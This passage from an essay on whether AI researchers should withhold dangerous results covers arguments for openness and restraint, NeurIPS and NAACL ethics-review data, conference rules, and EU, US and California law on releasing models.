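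Another premise is that defenders need the same material as attackers. An author who knows who the defenders are can give it to them alone, as Microsoft did with the DNA companies. That works badly when the most useful defender might be a student or a volunteer, and for some harms there is no defence to build.

The most common argument against withholding a result is that someone else will publish it anyway, so withholding it deprives honest users of it and protects nobody. The histories of GPT-2 and Google's quantum circuits give this considerable support, but the argument has two weaknesses. Even a delay of a few months can give defenders time to make repairs. And if every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, the prediction comes true only because they all believe it. Researchers can agree among themselves to wait, so the argument is weaker when the "someone else" is a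 colleague who might cooperate than when it is an intelligence service that won't. Such an agreement is difficult because it has to include nearly every group able to produce the result, and some of them are commercial rivals in different countries.

Finally, supporters of openness distrust the companies that would decide. Partnership on AI warns that publication rules could let a company protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". An independent body, like the one Shevlane proposed for structured access, could address much of this objection without making everything public.

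### The case for restraint

Supporters of restraint argue that an author can publish withheld work later but can't withdraw it once it is published. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues conclude in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that this should count in favour of waiting when the consequences are very uncertain. However, waiting can also do irreversible harm if a patient goes without a treatment, or if a company leaves a weakness unrepaired because nobody warned it.

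The next premise concerns groups that decide separately. Suppose ten laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The least cautious group decides for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A laboratory that wants to publish when others are holding back should therefore ask whether it has misjudged the danger. But giving each reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, they will block a harmless paper 65% of the time. A majority vote, like NSABB's in 2012, avoids both problems, but only if the people who could publish accept the result.

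A third argument is that small delays add up. Suppose a dangerous capability depends on five results, each building on the one before, and the authors of each wait three months:

5 × 3 months = 15 months

That could be enough time to build a defence or pass a law. But if outsiders reach two of the five results without waiting, the total falls to nine months. The delays also add up for people who want the beneficial uses and for defenders who build on the same results. None of the cases in the table tests this argument, because in each the authors delayed a single result or system.

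Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, suggested in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* that authors might suppress a finding that was hard to discover but easy to reproduce. The case for restraint is strongest then, because nobody else is likely to publish the result soon and many people could misuse it if someone did. GPT-2 fitted this description poorly, because its method was largely public and the main obstacle to copying it was cost. The quantum circuits did not fit it well either, since the main idea was in an earlier Google paper.

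### Proposals for shared rules, 2018 to 2021

In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) urged AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and let it influence their norms. It also recommended learning from fields with more experience of dangerous research, closer cooperation between policymakers and technical researchers, and bringing more kinds of experts into the discussion. It suggested studying several alternatives to full openness, including risk assessments before publication and sharing some results only with trusted organisations, but did not propose them as rules. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who defended OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 a year later.

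The following month, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss the likely negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. Hecht told Axios that potentially harmful research should be published with a discussion of technologies or policies that could reduce the harm. He did not want reviewers to reject a paper because of its negative effects. Clark disagreed and thought authors should withhold some work, even though this would slow research.

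Hecht's proposal would inform readers but would not keep anything from attackers. It might even give them ideas. Partnership on AI raised this problem and suggested that authors could submit a discussion of risks to the reviewers without publishing it.

In 2019 Leibowicz and colleagues asked AI researchers to act as the review panel of an imaginary company that had made a breakthrough, such as software that finds security flaws. Afterwards they surveyed 20 of the researchers. Some thought openness was almost always best, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field was going to restrict research, everyone should follow the same rules. The sample was tiny and the organisers called the survey unscientific, but in later years, too, support for common rules came more easily than agreement on what the rules should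 be.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations in 2021, two for each of three groups:

- **Researchers** should disclose more information in their papers, and should make it normal to discuss the consequences of research.
- **Research leaders** should review possible consequences earlier in a project, and praise staff who identify harmful ones.
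- **Conferences and journals** should make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and set up a separate process for papers that raise particular risks.

The recommendations mostly concern who should think about harm and when, and they contain no test for deciding whether to withhold a result. The emphasis on early review was sensible, because a warning at the start of a project can change its design, while a conference reviewer sees only the finished work.

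Partnership on AI also described how uncoordinated rules can put cautious researchers at a disadvantage. A team might decide not to publish its training data, and a conference might then reject the paper because it requires public data. A researcher who withholds a discovery may lose the credit to someone who publishes it later. To protect that credit, Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers deposit sensitive findings in a private repository that records the date. They also recommend that AI laboratories set up boards to review research for catastrophic risks.

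### What authors wrote for NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, put a version of Hecht's idea into practice in 2020. Every author had to include a statement on the work's broader impact, both good and bad, though they could write "not applicable" for very theoretical papers. It was unclear what would happen to a paper with a worrying statement. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), one page of the rules barred rejection based solely on the statement, while another allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

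In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words and ranged from two words to 4,337, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10% of authors effectively opted out. Opting out was most common in theory papers, at 25%.

Ashurst and colleagues counted related words in the statements to see whether authors emphasised benefits. On average, synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared 1.3 times and those of "limitation" 0.6 times. This method is crude, since a sentence can mention a negative effect only to deny it, but the result is what one would expect from authors who want reviewers to like their papers.

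Statements in computer vision, the field most relevant to lip reading and facial recognition, averaged 166 words, while those on language processing averaged 223 even with the GPT-3 paper excluded. Length is a poor measure of thought, but these averages give no sign that computer vision authors took unusual care, despite their field's obvious surveillance uses.

Experience outside AI had suggested that the task would be hard. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their proposed projects. Most named minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Some said they felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields.

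Prunkl and colleagues thought that impact statements could help researchers notice dangers early, but could also give false reassurance or turn ethics into a box-ticking exercise. NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. Dozens of researchers gave input on the checklist, according to NeurIPS (2021).

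### Whether reviewers changed or stopped any papers

According to an account quoted by Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, NeurIPS set up a pool of 22 ethics reviewers in 2020. The reviewers examined only 13 papers, which had done well in technical review but had raised concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

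The process grew in 2021. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers rejected one paper and accepted eight on ethical conditions, which all eight met. They described the reviews as educational rather than prohibitive, so the low number of rejections was partly intended. Many authors were advised to discuss a risk more fully, and a few to limit the distribution of code or data.

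Reviewers often disagreed about which papers needed attention. As an experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had picked papers at random, the expected overlap would have been:

23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.6 papers

The committees did better than chance, but whether a paper received an ethics review still depended heavily on who read it. Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other about whether there was an ethical problem in about a quarter of the papers that two of them examined.

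Ordinary reviewers failed to flag some papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, and the organisers found these only by searching for keywords late in the process. Reviewers could have missed a lip-reading paper like Google's in the same way.

Results were similar at NAACL, a language-processing conference. NAACL says its reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers to an ethics committee in 2021. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, seven papers were conditionally accepted, and one of these was eventually rejected. Most of the conditions concerned the treatment of human subjects and permission to collect data. These are matters of how researchers did the work, which conferences find easier to judge than how others might later use it.

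The number of papers flagged at NeurIPS rose to 474 in 2022 and 502 in 2023, although the 2023 figure was a smaller share of submissions. NeurIPS (2023) took the falling share as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Reviewers may equally have become less inclined to flag papers, or better at telling which needed it.

All these checks come late, because many authors post their papers online before a conference reviews them. Rejecting such a paper denies its authors prestige, but the method is already public.

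### Conference and journal rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but no separate impact statement. Its Code of Ethics, introduced in 2023, says models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before they get access. Authors who find a security flaw in a system should follow its owner's disclosure procedure. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

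Under the surveillance clause, researchers should consult local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data. They should not use surveillance to predict protected characteristics such as race, or to endanger anyone's well-being. A paper like Google's, trained on public videos and intended for patients, would probably satisfy the clause if the authors discussed eavesdropping. NeurIPS would also let them keep the code private if they explained why and provided a detailed description in its place.

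ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has kept an impact statement, which does not count towards the page limit. For applications directly connected to human rights, such as weapons, ICML asks for a thoughtful discussion of the risks. But it also tells authors that "easy availability of code" will count in its decisions, so those who withhold code for safety reasons might be at a disadvantage. Many language-processing conferences use a checklist from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service that asks authors to discuss social effects. The checklist is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS one.

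None of these conferences sets a level of danger above which authors must withhold something, and journals have not agreed on one either. *Nature*'s exception for AlphaFold 3 and *Science*'s for the toxin data were decisions about individual papers, and the US policy of July 2026 on dangerous biology leaves such decisions largely to the journals.

### What the law says about releasing models

European law treats publishing a paper differently from releasing a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Its duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, which can include offering it as a free download.

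Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are partly exempt, as Kapoor and colleagues noted when negotiators had just finished the law. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep the documentation or give information to those companies. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

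The Act does not require a licence to publish weights, but it lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order could not affect copies already downloaded.

No U.S. federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and in 2024 the department recommended monitoring rather than restricting them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued an export rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, before most companies had to comply.

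The government can still intervene in particular cases, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Published research has more protection, because US export rules generally exempt information that is freely available to the public and the Constitution protects scientific papers as speech. It is less clear how far that constitutional protection extends to a model's weights, which are numbers that people can read but mainly want for running the model.

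California goes further than federal law. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It leaves the decision to release a model to the developer.
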